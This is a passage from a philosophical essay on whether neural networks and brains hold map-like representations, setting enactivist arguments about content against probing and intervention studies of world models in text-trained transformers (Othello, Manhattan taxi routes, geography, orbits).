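Artificial networks can develop similar patterns. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to track its position in a simulated enclosure from its speed and turning. Some of its units became active at regularly spaced spots, much like grid cells, though nobody had programmed them to. An agent that used the network then learned to find goals and take shortcuts. This suggested that grids are a good way to track position and that any learner might discover them.

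Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained networks with many designs and settings, and found that the networks often learned to track position without developing grid-like units. Whether grids appeared, and how far apart their spots were, depended heavily on how the researchers had encoded the positions the network had to report. In Banino's experiment, the training targets included the activity of simulated place cells.

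The mathematics makes this criticism plausible. Nalluru and colleagues note that principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data, produces grid-like patterns when it is applied to place-cell activity and its weights can't be negative. A network that has to reproduce place-cell activity might therefore develop grids because they summarise its targets efficiently. The grids could still be useful for navigation, but their appearance doesn't show that tracking position requires them. A network that tracks position without them may represent it just as well.

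### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine and transformers

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which James Whittington and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to predict what it will encounter next as it moves around an environment. One part of the model, corresponding to the entorhinal cortex, tracks position. Another, corresponding to the hippocampus, stores what the model encountered at each position. Suppose it has learned from other environments that a step north, east, south and west leads back to the start. In a new environment, it can predict what it will encounter after the last step west, even though it has never taken that step, because it has stored what was at the start. Parts of the model come to behave like grid cells and place cells.

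*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) shows that this model is mathematically close to a transformer. Both retrieve a memory by comparing a query with stored keys. In simplified form, if the query is q and each stored item has a key k and a value v, a simple associative memory returns

Σ (q · k) v

where q · k is a number that grows with the match between query and key. A transformer's attention mechanism does almost the same, but first converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If the matches are 2 for a memory of the clearing and 0 for one of the river, the simple memory weights them 2 and 0, while attention weights them about 0.88 and 0.12. In the modified transformer, the keys and queries carry information about position, which the network learns to update as it moves. It too developed spatial patterns like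 those in the brain.

The article argues that transformers are closely related to the brain because the mathematics links them to models of the hippocampus, not because they learn the same patterns. Those models might be wrong about the brain. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers in general, on the grounds that attention, like the hippocampus, binds separate items together and retrieves them from partial cues. It too describes the analogy as functional, not anatomical.

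None of this means that a transformer's states represent places. The attention formula is the same whether the stored items come from locations, words, pieces of an image or fragments of sound, and transformers process all of these. The formula therefore describes how a network retrieves something, but not what that thing stands for. Similar patterns of activity don't determine what it stands for either.

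If place cells represent locations, they do so partly because rats have used the match between the cells and the ground to reach food. A network with the same relations among its units would represent locations only if the match helped it perform a task of its own. Navigation networks have such a task, at least in a simulated space, since they succeed or fail according to where they end up. A model trained on text might contain equally orderly spatial structure, but it is trained only to predict the next token.

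## The radical enactivist objection that resemblance is not content

The match between a rat's place cells and the ground could help the rat find food without giving the cells any content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a position that implies this. They argue that basic minds, such as those of animals, have no content. They don't extend this to people who can talk and write, whose thoughts can be true or false. Enactivists explain the mind mainly by how organisms interact with their surroundings, and the more conservative among them still give content a role in all cognition.

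### The hard problem of content

Their argument has four premises:

1. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be accurate or true.
2. Anyone who explains minds in natural terms has to explain where such conditions come from, and can't simply assume them.
3. Covariation and resemblance are natural relations, but neither of them provides conditions of accuracy.
4. Basic minds have no other natural source of these conditions.

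If all four are true, basic minds have no content. *Radicalizing Enactivism* presents the hard problem of content as the challenge of explaining truth, reference and accuracy in natural terms.

Two states covary, in Hutto and Myin's sense, if they occur together lawfully or reliably enough, as smoke and fire do. If a machine in a theatre produces smoke without fire, someone in the audience may wrongly believe that the building is burning, but the smoke isn't wrong about anything.

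Tree rings illustrate the same point about resemblance. In many climates a tree adds one ring a year, and the ring is wider after a good growing season, so the order and widths of the rings match the order and quality of the years. In a severe drought some trees form no ring at all. A hundred-year-old tree may then have only 99 rings, and a forester who counts them will get its age wrong, but that mistake is the forester's rather than the tree's.

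In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto apply this argument to structural representation. People can use the tides to work out where the moon is, and their conclusions may be true or false, but the height of the water is neither. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto take defenders of structural representation to argue that a structure can mirror its target more or less accurately, which gives it conditions of accuracy and therefore content. But "accurately" may mean only "closely" here. A worn coin matches a new one less closely than another new coin does, but we wouldn't call it mistaken.

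Gładziejewski can accept all of this, since he never claimed that resemblance is enough. A tree doesn't use the match between its rings and the years, whereas a rat may well use the match between its place cells and the ground. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto agree that an animal's success can depend on such a match, but deny that this gives the match any content.

### How language is supposed to make the difference

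Hutto and Myin think that content arises with social practices, especially the use of public language. Suppose the members of a group call "tiger" to warn each other. If someone calls when there is only a deer, the others object, and the caller has to take it back. The call is right or wrong by a standard that the group maintains, whatever the caller does next.

Animals without such practices can still direct their behaviour at particular things. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that a theory based on natural selection can explain why a frog snaps at certain targets, but they think it can't determine whether the frog's visual system represents those targets as flies, as food or as black dots. The sentences "there is a fly" and "there is food" mean different things, even if every fly is food for the frog. In their view, an adequate theory of content must explain such differences.

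In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), Hutto and Myin hold that content has special properties found nowhere else in nature, so minds capable of contentful thought differ in kind from basic ones. Not all enactivists accept this. *From Deed to Word* draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that contentful practices are a further extension of action, not a difference in kind.

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. If nature contains no source of accuracy conditions, then speech can't have them either, and nothing anyone says is true, including the claim that basic minds lack content. If social practices can provide accuracy conditions, then nature does contain a source, and Hutto and Myin must explain why brains can't provide them too.

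Hutto and Myin could answer that a group can hold speakers to a standard that no individual speaker sets, whereas a lone animal can only succeed or fail. That difference is real, but people can correct a false alarm only if they can tell a deer from a tiger, so the group's standard depends on abilities its members share with animals. Hutto and Myin still have to explain how practices built on contentless abilities come to have content, which is a version of the problem they raise for everyone else.

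### Generative models as skills

Kirchhoff and Robertson defend a non-representational reading of predictive processing, although the constant talk of models and hypotheses among the theory's proponents might seem to count against enactivism. They deny that the Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure misrepresentation. On such a reading, an organism with a large prediction error is badly adjusted to its surroundings but hasn't necessarily represented them falsely.

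Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues similarly treat low prediction error as a sign that a whole animal is well attuned to its environment. Pendulum clocks illustrate the idea. In the 17th century the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two clocks hanging from the same beam fall into a shared rhythm, because each slightly shakes the beam. An observer could use one clock to predict the other, but neither clock infers anything about the other.

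In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, Facchin gives a more detailed account of what a generative model would be on such a reading. When you walk towards an object, its image on your retina expands, and when you back away, it shrinks. Philosophers call such regular links between movement and sensation sensorimotor contingencies. A brain that couldn't predict how eye movements would change what it sees would receive a large error whenever the eyes moved. So a system that keeps its error low while acting must have mastered these links, and Facchin concludes that a generative model is the structure that gives it this mastery.

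Facchin reaches this conclusion without relying on the hard problem of content. He starts from conditions that defenders of representation accept, for example that content must be about a definite thing in the outside world rather than the state of the retina. He then examines the robot that learned which way to turn in a T-shaped maze, and argues that its activity patterns, its connections and its network as a whole all fail to meet these conditions.

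Calling a generative model a skill doesn't by itself show that it represents nothing. A driver may be good at anticipating how a car will respond because something in the driver's brain resembles how the car behaves. Likewise, a structure that resembles the links between movement and sensation, and works because of that resemblance, could represent those links. Facchin needs the condition about the outside world to rule this out. His argument is therefore stronger against the claim that the robot represents its maze than against the claim that it represents how its own input changes as it moves.

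### Do rats consult their maps?

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto's second argument doesn't depend on any theory of content. Even if a structure could represent just by working as a map, without having content, they see no good evidence that rats use their place cells that way.

They discuss an experiment by Johnson and Redish (2007), in which rats ran through mazes with food on only one side. A wrong choice at the last turning meant running about three metres before the rat had another chance. Trained rats often paused there, and during the pause, place cells for one return path fired in sequence, followed by those for the other, regardless of which way the rat was facing.

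As Segundo-Ortin and Hutto point out, and Johnson and Redish accept, the rat was comparing its options only if some process also evaluated the two sequences and turned the result into a choice. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that such anticipatory firing is an early part of the action itself and not a separate act of planning.

Researchers later found that inactivating the hippocampus can make rats choose worse. This strengthens the case for map use a little, but it doesn't show that rats compare paths.

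New recordings could settle this disagreement about rats, but not the one about content. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) draws a similar distinction. Some objections are conceptual and deny that meeting the conditions for structural representation is enough to make something a representation. Others are empirical and deny that the best theories in cognitive science involve anything that meets those conditions.

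Enactivists also need to explain what neural processing contributes to perception if it doesn't produce representations, a question Schlicht and Starzak (2019) raise. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer that it coordinates an organism's responses, and that brain areas can form temporary combinations that resemble whatever the task involves. They still use resemblance in their explanation, so they and Gładziejewski could agree on every detail of the mechanism and disagree only about whether it has content.

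### An animal with an outdated map

The rat in the ring-shaped corridor has learned the layout of its six places, A to F, each a metre from the next, and its food is at C. One night someone walls off the passage between B and C. The next morning the rat sets out from A, meets the wall at B, turns back and goes round the other way. It covers six metres, although it could have reached C in four by going that way from the start. When it sets out, its brain is in the same state as the day before, when the route through B took it to the food in two metres.

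Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would explain the failure by the mismatch between the rat's map and the corridor. This explanation also predicts which other trips among the 15 pairs of places will go wrong.

| Pairs of places | What happens if the rat takes the shortest route on its old map |
|---|---|
| A–C, B–C, B–D | It meets the wall |
| A–D, B–E, C–F | It may meet the wall, because both ways round are three metres long |
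| The other nine | It arrives as usual |

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto can accept every entry in the table. They would say that the rat's tendencies suit yesterday's corridor better than today's, and that "mismatch" explains everything that "inaccuracy" does. The philosopher Frances Egan has made a related objection to Shea's account, that content plays no explanatory role in it.

One reply is that the rat's map has a function. Unlike the tree's rings, it is supposed to match something. On Shea's account, learning stabilised the rat's way of choosing routes partly because its map matched the ground and so led it to food. A mismatch is then a failure by a standard that comes from the rat's own history, not from an observer such as a forester. Miłkowski holds that philosophers solved the hard problem of content in this general way decades ago. He says Hutto and Myin overlook how little the main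 naturalistic theories of content rely on covariation alone.

Miłkowski also draws on the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay, who took the meaning of a message to be how it changes what its receiver is ready to do. The lamp on a stereo has only two states, but seeing it go out can affect many of a listener's later choices. Similarly, a single connection between place cells can affect every journey that might pass through B and C.

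An enactivist can answer that function sets the wrong kind of standard. A heart is supposed to pump blood, but a failing heart isn't false, and a worn key that no longer fits its lock doesn't misdescribe the lock. If the rat's map is likewise only a tool that no longer fits, appealing to its function doesn't show that it has content.

However, the rat's map can be wrong about a passage even on a day when every journey succeeds, whereas a key fails only by not opening its lock. If the rat travels only between A and E, it goes through F and never meets the wall. The map's connection between B and C still fails to match the corridor, and would mislead the rat on a different journey. So the standard for this part of the map isn't simply that the current action should succeed, even though the standard comes from past successes.

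How the rat learns from its mistake could also matter. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto imagine a device that tries one key after another until a lock opens. It responds to each mismatch, and they see no need to say that it represents the mismatch. It always takes the next key, whatever was wrong with the last one. But suppose the rat, after meeting the wall once, weakens only the connection between B and C. It will then also choose the right way from B to D, a journey it hasn't attempted since the wall went up. The correction is specific to one relation in the corridor and useful for several tasks.

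This seems enough to give the connection a condition of accuracy, namely that there is a passage between B and C. It may not be enough for content in Hutto and Myin's sense, because it doesn't determine whether the rat represents the passage as a passage, as a way to food or as somewhere it can run.

### Lee's two problems

Lee (2019), in *Structural representation and the two problems of content*, separates the hard problem of content, which is how a structure can have any content at all, from the problem of content determination, which is why it has one content and not another. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto illustrate the second problem with a map of Sydney that also happens to match New York to some degree.

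Segundo-Ortin and Hutto are willing to set the second problem aside. They mention proposals that a structure's target depends on what the system uses it for, or on what it evolved or developed to deal with. O'Brien, for example, thinks that a system's behavioral dispositions restrict what its internal states are about. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object that such proposals explain which of several possible contents a structure has without showing that it has any.

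Lee accepts that covariation doesn't solve the hard problem. He appeals instead to non-natural information, which a state carries if it stands in for something that need not be the case. The rat's connection between B and C would still carry this information after the wall went up. Lee concedes that no adequate theory yet justifies the notion, but argues that it is too useful to give up, especially for explaining cases where a system adjusts its behaviour because of a mismatch between an internal structure and its task. If the hard problem requires scientists to abandon such explanations, he thinks we should question how severe the problem is.

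Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that this assumes content instead of explaining it. Miłkowski had earlier argued that Hutto and Myin misplace the burden of proof. He reasoned that scientists rely on measurement without first explaining what makes a measurement objective, so a neuroscientist can use representations to explain navigation without first explaining representation. That seems right about the neuroscientist, but it doesn't help Gładziejewski, who aims to establish what makes something a representation.

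Daniel Williams (not the Williams who writes about text-bound models) defends the bolder reply that predictive processing can end the "representation wars" between those who believe in internal representations and those who don't. Some critics had proposed that "prediction" in the brain might mean only correlation, as when one variable predicts another. Williams answers that this explains neither what the brain's anticipations are for nor how they come to be so good. A model of the causes of the input explains both, because the organism needs good predictions to stay alive and the model's structure makes them possible.

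This is a strong objection to anyone who describes anticipation without explaining it. It has less force against Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, who accept that internal structures can resemble external ones and help an animal succeed. They would ask why a useful resemblance should count as accurate.

Williams also argues that critics ask for the wrong kind of content. Maps usually lack the fine-grained, determinate contents of sentences, and are better or worse for a purpose instead of simply true or false. In his view, scientists need not find sentence-like meanings in the brain. This largely answers the complaint about the frog. A street map without labels can show where two roads meet without showing whether the place is a junction, a landmark or somewhere to cross, and a frog's or rat's brain can likewise represent something without making such distinctions.

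It doesn't explain how a brain gets even the coarser content of a map. Williams thinks the main question is how neural structures come to mirror the causes that matter to an organism, and that this is a question for neuroscience. But neuroscientists could describe the match completely without showing that it is supposed to hold. Showing that requires the reply from function. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a functional standard for each part of a map is enough for content, or whether content also requires something like the distinctions that language makes. For a theory about maps, the weaker requirement seems more reasonable.

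### Fictionalism and moderation

Adrian Downey proposed in 2018 that the brain contains no representations, but that talk of them may still be indispensable for understanding how predictive processing works. Fictionalists treat such talk as a useful fiction. A physics teacher who describes a ball rolling down a frictionless slope doesn't believe such slopes exist, but the description helps students understand real ones.

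Facchin reports that Downey, like the philosopher Nico Orlandi, considers the theory's posits separately and argues that those such as priors and predictions work only as detectors or biases. Kiefer and Hohwy object that the representation is the whole generative model, of which priors and predictions are parts. These parts need not be representations themselves, just as a single line on a street map need not be a map.

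Fictionalism lets scientists keep their vocabulary without solving the hard problem. However, when their best explanations can't do without something, scientists usually take that as a reason to believe in it, so a fictionalist has to explain why representations are an exception. The physics teacher can truthfully say that some real slopes have very little friction. Similarly, a fictionalist about the rat could say that its connections match the corridor and that its success depends on the match. Only the claim that the connections are accurate would then be fictional, and anyone who accepts the reply from function will think this claim is literally true.

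Dolega takes the moderate position that generative models function as representations, but that their content remains an open question. Each level of a predictive hierarchy models the one below, so a high level might represent tigers or only the activity of the next level down. Dolega notes that information about the senses passes up through the levels, but doubts that this determines which features of the world each level represents.

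He also points out that a useful model can contain variables that correspond to nothing in the outside world. An animal might learn to posit a single hidden cause for two features that usually occur together, when no such cause exists. Its predictions would be good as long as its surroundings stayed the same. Other variables, such as how tasty something is, may depend as much on the animal as on the world.

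These difficulties concern content determination, so they would remain even if everyone agreed that function and resemblance together can produce content. They are less serious for the rat in the corridor, because an experimenter can compare the connections between its place cells with the passages it runs through. For a high level in a predictive hierarchy, an experimenter would first have to find out which part of the world, if any, its states should match.

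## Evidence of world-like structure inside text-trained models

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, change any of them and run the same input again, whereas they can record only a small sample of a rat's neurons. They have used this access to study networks trained only on sequences of symbols. They pick a domain whose structure they already know, such as colours, cities, game boards or streets, and check whether the network's activity matches that structure. Some of these networks learned from ordinary text. Others learned from lists of game moves or driving directions, which makes them easier to check because the researchers know exactly what produced the symbols.

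### Two ways to find a match

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of similarities. Suppose a network produces an activity pattern for each of "red", "orange" and "blue". To the human eye, red and orange are the most similar pair, then red and blue, then orange and blue. In the network, red and orange are also the most similar, but orange and blue come second. The two rankings agree on two of the three comparisons between pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons, so here it is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

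A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a city's latitude, from a network's activity. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the probe on some cities and test it on others, because a probe with thousands of weights could memorise the latitudes of a few hundred cities.

Even a probe that passes this test may have found information that the network never uses. Suppose the activity of one unit rises exactly with latitude, but every connection from that unit to later layers has a weight of zero. A probe will read the latitude perfectly, yet changing the unit's activity will not affect the network's output. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that decoding shows only a correlation, and that researchers have to change the activity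 to show that the network relies on the decoded information. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a language model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how language models represent colour words with how people see colours. They placed each colour word in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look, by averaging the positions of the chips given that name in an existing survey of 51 people and 330 colour chips. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn by guessing hidden words or spotting replaced ones instead of predicting the next token. They put each word into 366 sentences like "the skirt is red" and averaged the resulting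 activity.

For the 18 most common colour words, the best layer of BERT reached a tau of 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. Without ties, a tau of 0.24 means the rankings agree on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant match remained. The original match was coarse. In both spaces, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order of similarity within such groups didn't consistently match.

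Linear probes seemed to do much better. They explained far more of the variation in the chips' colours than the same probes did with shuffled colours. The difference was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. However, simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same test. These scores were probably high partly because each chip's activity pattern was a weighted average over the names people gave it, so a probe could partly place a new chip by the names it shared with chips the probe was trained on. Abdou and colleagues didn't alter the activity, so their study doesn't show whether the models use the match.

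### Places and dates

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in next-token predictors. They fed the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and headlines to Llama-2, Meta's family of pretrained language models, and fitted linear probes to the activity at the last token of each name. The table gives the share of variation that the probes explained on names they hadn't seen (R²).

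| What the probe predicted | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | Llama-2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

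More flexible, non-linear probes did little or no better. But a good score doesn't guarantee that the geometry is in the network. Suppose the network had only one unit for each country. A probe could give the unit for France a weight equal to the latitude of central France, do the same for every other country, and so place each city in the middle of its country. The map would then be in the probe's weights, and the network would only encode which country each city is in.

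Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training. For each city, they measured error as the fraction of places that the probe put closer to the city's true position than it put the city itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the network itself has the geometry, since the network might instead group places into a hierarchy that includes regions larger than countries. The evidence for time is stronger, because leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

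Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity tracked latitude or date, although nobody had trained those neurons on coordinates. To test whether a model's output depends on such a neuron, they fixed the neuron's activity at various values while the model completed sentences saying when a work was written. This kind of intervention could show that the model uses a date, but not that it uses the distances between places, as a traveller does with a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these features belong to a larger causal model, but say they haven't shown it.

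### A game board that nobody described

Interventions worked better in a smaller world, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as C4, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to C5.

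The network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games. Non-linear probes classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights.

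Li and colleagues then changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and illegal moves as errors. In 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

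Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed, with errors above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong relation. The network encodes in a simple way whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% with "black" and "white". When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activity for a square, the network chose moves as if the disc had changed sides, with 0.10 errors on average. Because changing the encoded relation changed the moves, this result answers a worry raised by Newman's objection, that researchers who try several relations will eventually find one that fits.

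The network's internal board explains only part of how it chooses moves. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board, so it may have shortcuts for crowded boards. Edits to the internal board still changed its late-game moves correctly, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcuts.

It's less clear that this is a map, because 64 separate codes, one for each square, could be 64 receptors. The network must combine information about squares that lie in a line, since a move's legality depends on them, and this fits Shea's requirement that a system use several related parts together. But Li and colleagues found only a rough grid-like arrangement among the probe's directions for different squares, and some of it was there even in the random network. The evidence is much stronger for what the network encodes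 about each square than for how it encodes which squares are neighbours.

### Taxi routes and an impossible Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can also be misleadingly easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the discs will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

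"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" describes transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which it models as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, another on shortest paths with some noise in the street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

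Vafa and colleagues' stricter test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation legal after one route must be legal after the other. They took continuations that were likely under the network after one route and checked whether the network also gave each turn a probability above 1% after the other. A perfect model scores 1. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

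They also reconstructed the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. Adding random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate produced a map much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the distortions. Replacing 1% of the shortest-path network's turns with random legal detours cut its valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network handled detours far better, but only 51% of its routes were valid when 75% of its turns were replaced by the legal turn it rated least likely.

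### A good map and a lost driver

Gładziejewski distinguishes a bad map from a mistaken position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and argue that it had a good map and went wrong mainly by losing track of its position.

For each intersection, the researchers averaged the network's activity when the taxi was there. On new rides, the average closest to the network's activity identified the taxi's intersection 99.7% of the time. They then "teleported" the taxi by editing the network's activity, subtracting the pattern for the taxi's real position and adding the pattern for another. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network output the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

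Teleporting the taxi resembles the experiment that shifted a mouse's estimate of its position. It shows that the network uses a position signal, but a receptor could provide such a signal. In a more direct test of the map, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a direction, and recorded which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the intersection at the other end. So the transitions between patterns match the connections between places, and a defender of structural representation can cite this structure as a vehicle.

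The map's weakness is that thousands of intersection patterns share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the pattern for a wrong intersection can overwhelm it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the two-route test rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so many failures on that test remained. But in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had located both routes at the same, correct intersection before the continuation began.

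The other two networks have no such defence.

| Training routes | Score on the two-route test (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | Street connections a probe recovered (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

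Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the right intersection in 91% of examples from the shortest-path network. The contrast suggests that such scores depend heavily on how the probe decodes the network's activity and which places appear most often in the examples.

A linear probe could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from the network with the good map (R² = 0.988), but Beckmann and colleagues say they have no evidence that the network uses this layout. It does use a separate signal for the direction of the destination. Without that signal, it still made legal turns but had trouble reaching distant destinations. So the network uses something like a diagram of connections together with a compass, and may not use a scale map. Nobody has applied Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's distortion test to its map.

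Better training improves such maps. Beckmann and colleagues found that a probe could recover 94.8% of street connections, up from 81.9%, when they trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that adding layers helped greatly on the taxi task, but widening them barely helped.

### Orbits without gravity

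Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) asked whether a network that predicts where planets will be has learned the mechanics behind their motion. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

The test examines how a network learns a new task. Newton's laws determine a planet's path from masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network organises its input by these quantities, then after a little further training on any simple function of them, it should give similar answers for systems with similar values. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

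The researchers also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, such as the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

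Part of this failure is unsurprising. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so encoding that mass would do little to help a network that only has to predict positions. But distance affects the orbit, and three of the five formulas left it out.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same kind of test to Othello. Networks that played legal moves about 90% of the time or more were poor at learning new functions of the board, and tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. This shows that the networks don't readily reuse an internal board for new tasks, but they could still have one for predicting moves. The taxi network also gave similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, and still distinguished nearly all of them. The grouping even helped, because a taxi that mistook one such intersection for another would still make a legal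 turn.

### What the small worlds imply for large models

For large language models, the evidence of failure is mostly behavioural. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study gave eight of them puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on the test used on the taxi networks. The best of the eight scored 0.53. Given the taxi case, it would be rash to infer that these models had no coherent picture of the seats, since they might have had one and used it badly. Beckmann and colleagues cite work by Lepori and colleagues (2026) that found this kind of gap directly, showing that language models can form a representation from their prompt and still fail to use it.

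Leaving aside what any of these structures is about, the matches vary a good deal.

| Domain | How close the match is | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | Coarse groups only | None from these studies |
| Places | Good worldwide, poor within New York City | None for distances between places |
| Dates | Good, and holds for centuries the probe hasn't seen | Limited to single neurons |
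| Othello squares | Nearly perfect after training on random games | Strong |
| Manhattan streets | Close after random walks, poor after shortest paths | Strong for positions, less direct for connections |
| Forces on planets | No sign of the true law | None |

Comparisons with shuffled labels and untrained networks, along with successful edits, make it unlikely that the better matches are coincidences. But Williams warns that a model may match the world only because it matches something else, which for a language model could be the text. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier researchers recovered rough geography just from which place names occur together.

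The closest matches also come from unusual training data. Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello network trained on random games passed their tests, while one trained on championship games failed them. Similarly, training on random walks produced a better street map than training on efficient routes. People who play to win or drive to a destination leave most possible moves untried. Almost everything people write is purposeful too, so a language model's training text may resemble the championship games more than the random ones. But that text is far larger and more varied than either set of games, and nobody has yet measured whether its size and variety matter more than its purposefulness.

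## Whether text-trained models use resemblance to the world or to text

People often mention neighbouring cities together, so a map of cities inside a language model could be about the Earth or only about people's writing.

### The octopus and the telegraph

The best-known argument for the second answer is a thought experiment from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself, with the signals the other would probably have sent. When the castaway telegraphs about coconuts, the octopus may reply sensibly, but its reply doesn't seem to be about coconuts, because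 it has never connected that signal with a coconut. Bender and Koller think a model that learns only from text is in the same position.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail on questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) omit this prediction from their version of the argument because language models often answer such questions plausibly. The argument doesn't depend on the prediction, since even an octopus that never failed would have learned only from signals.

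Anders Søgaard replied in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) by appealing to structural resemblance. Suppose one island has four landmarks around its coast, in the order spring, beach, wreck, grove, then back to the spring. The castaway who lives there tends to mention neighbouring landmarks in the same message. The table shows how many of her messages mention each pair and, on the diagonal, how many mention each landmark at all.

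| | Spring | Beach | Wreck | Grove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **Beach** | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| **Wreck** | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| **Grove** | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

If the octopus treats each row as the coordinates of a point, the spring is about 32 units from the beach and from the grove, and about 42 from the wreck. The other rows follow the same pattern, so the four points form a ring in the same order as the coast. The octopus can do this without seeing the island or knowing that the signals stand for places.

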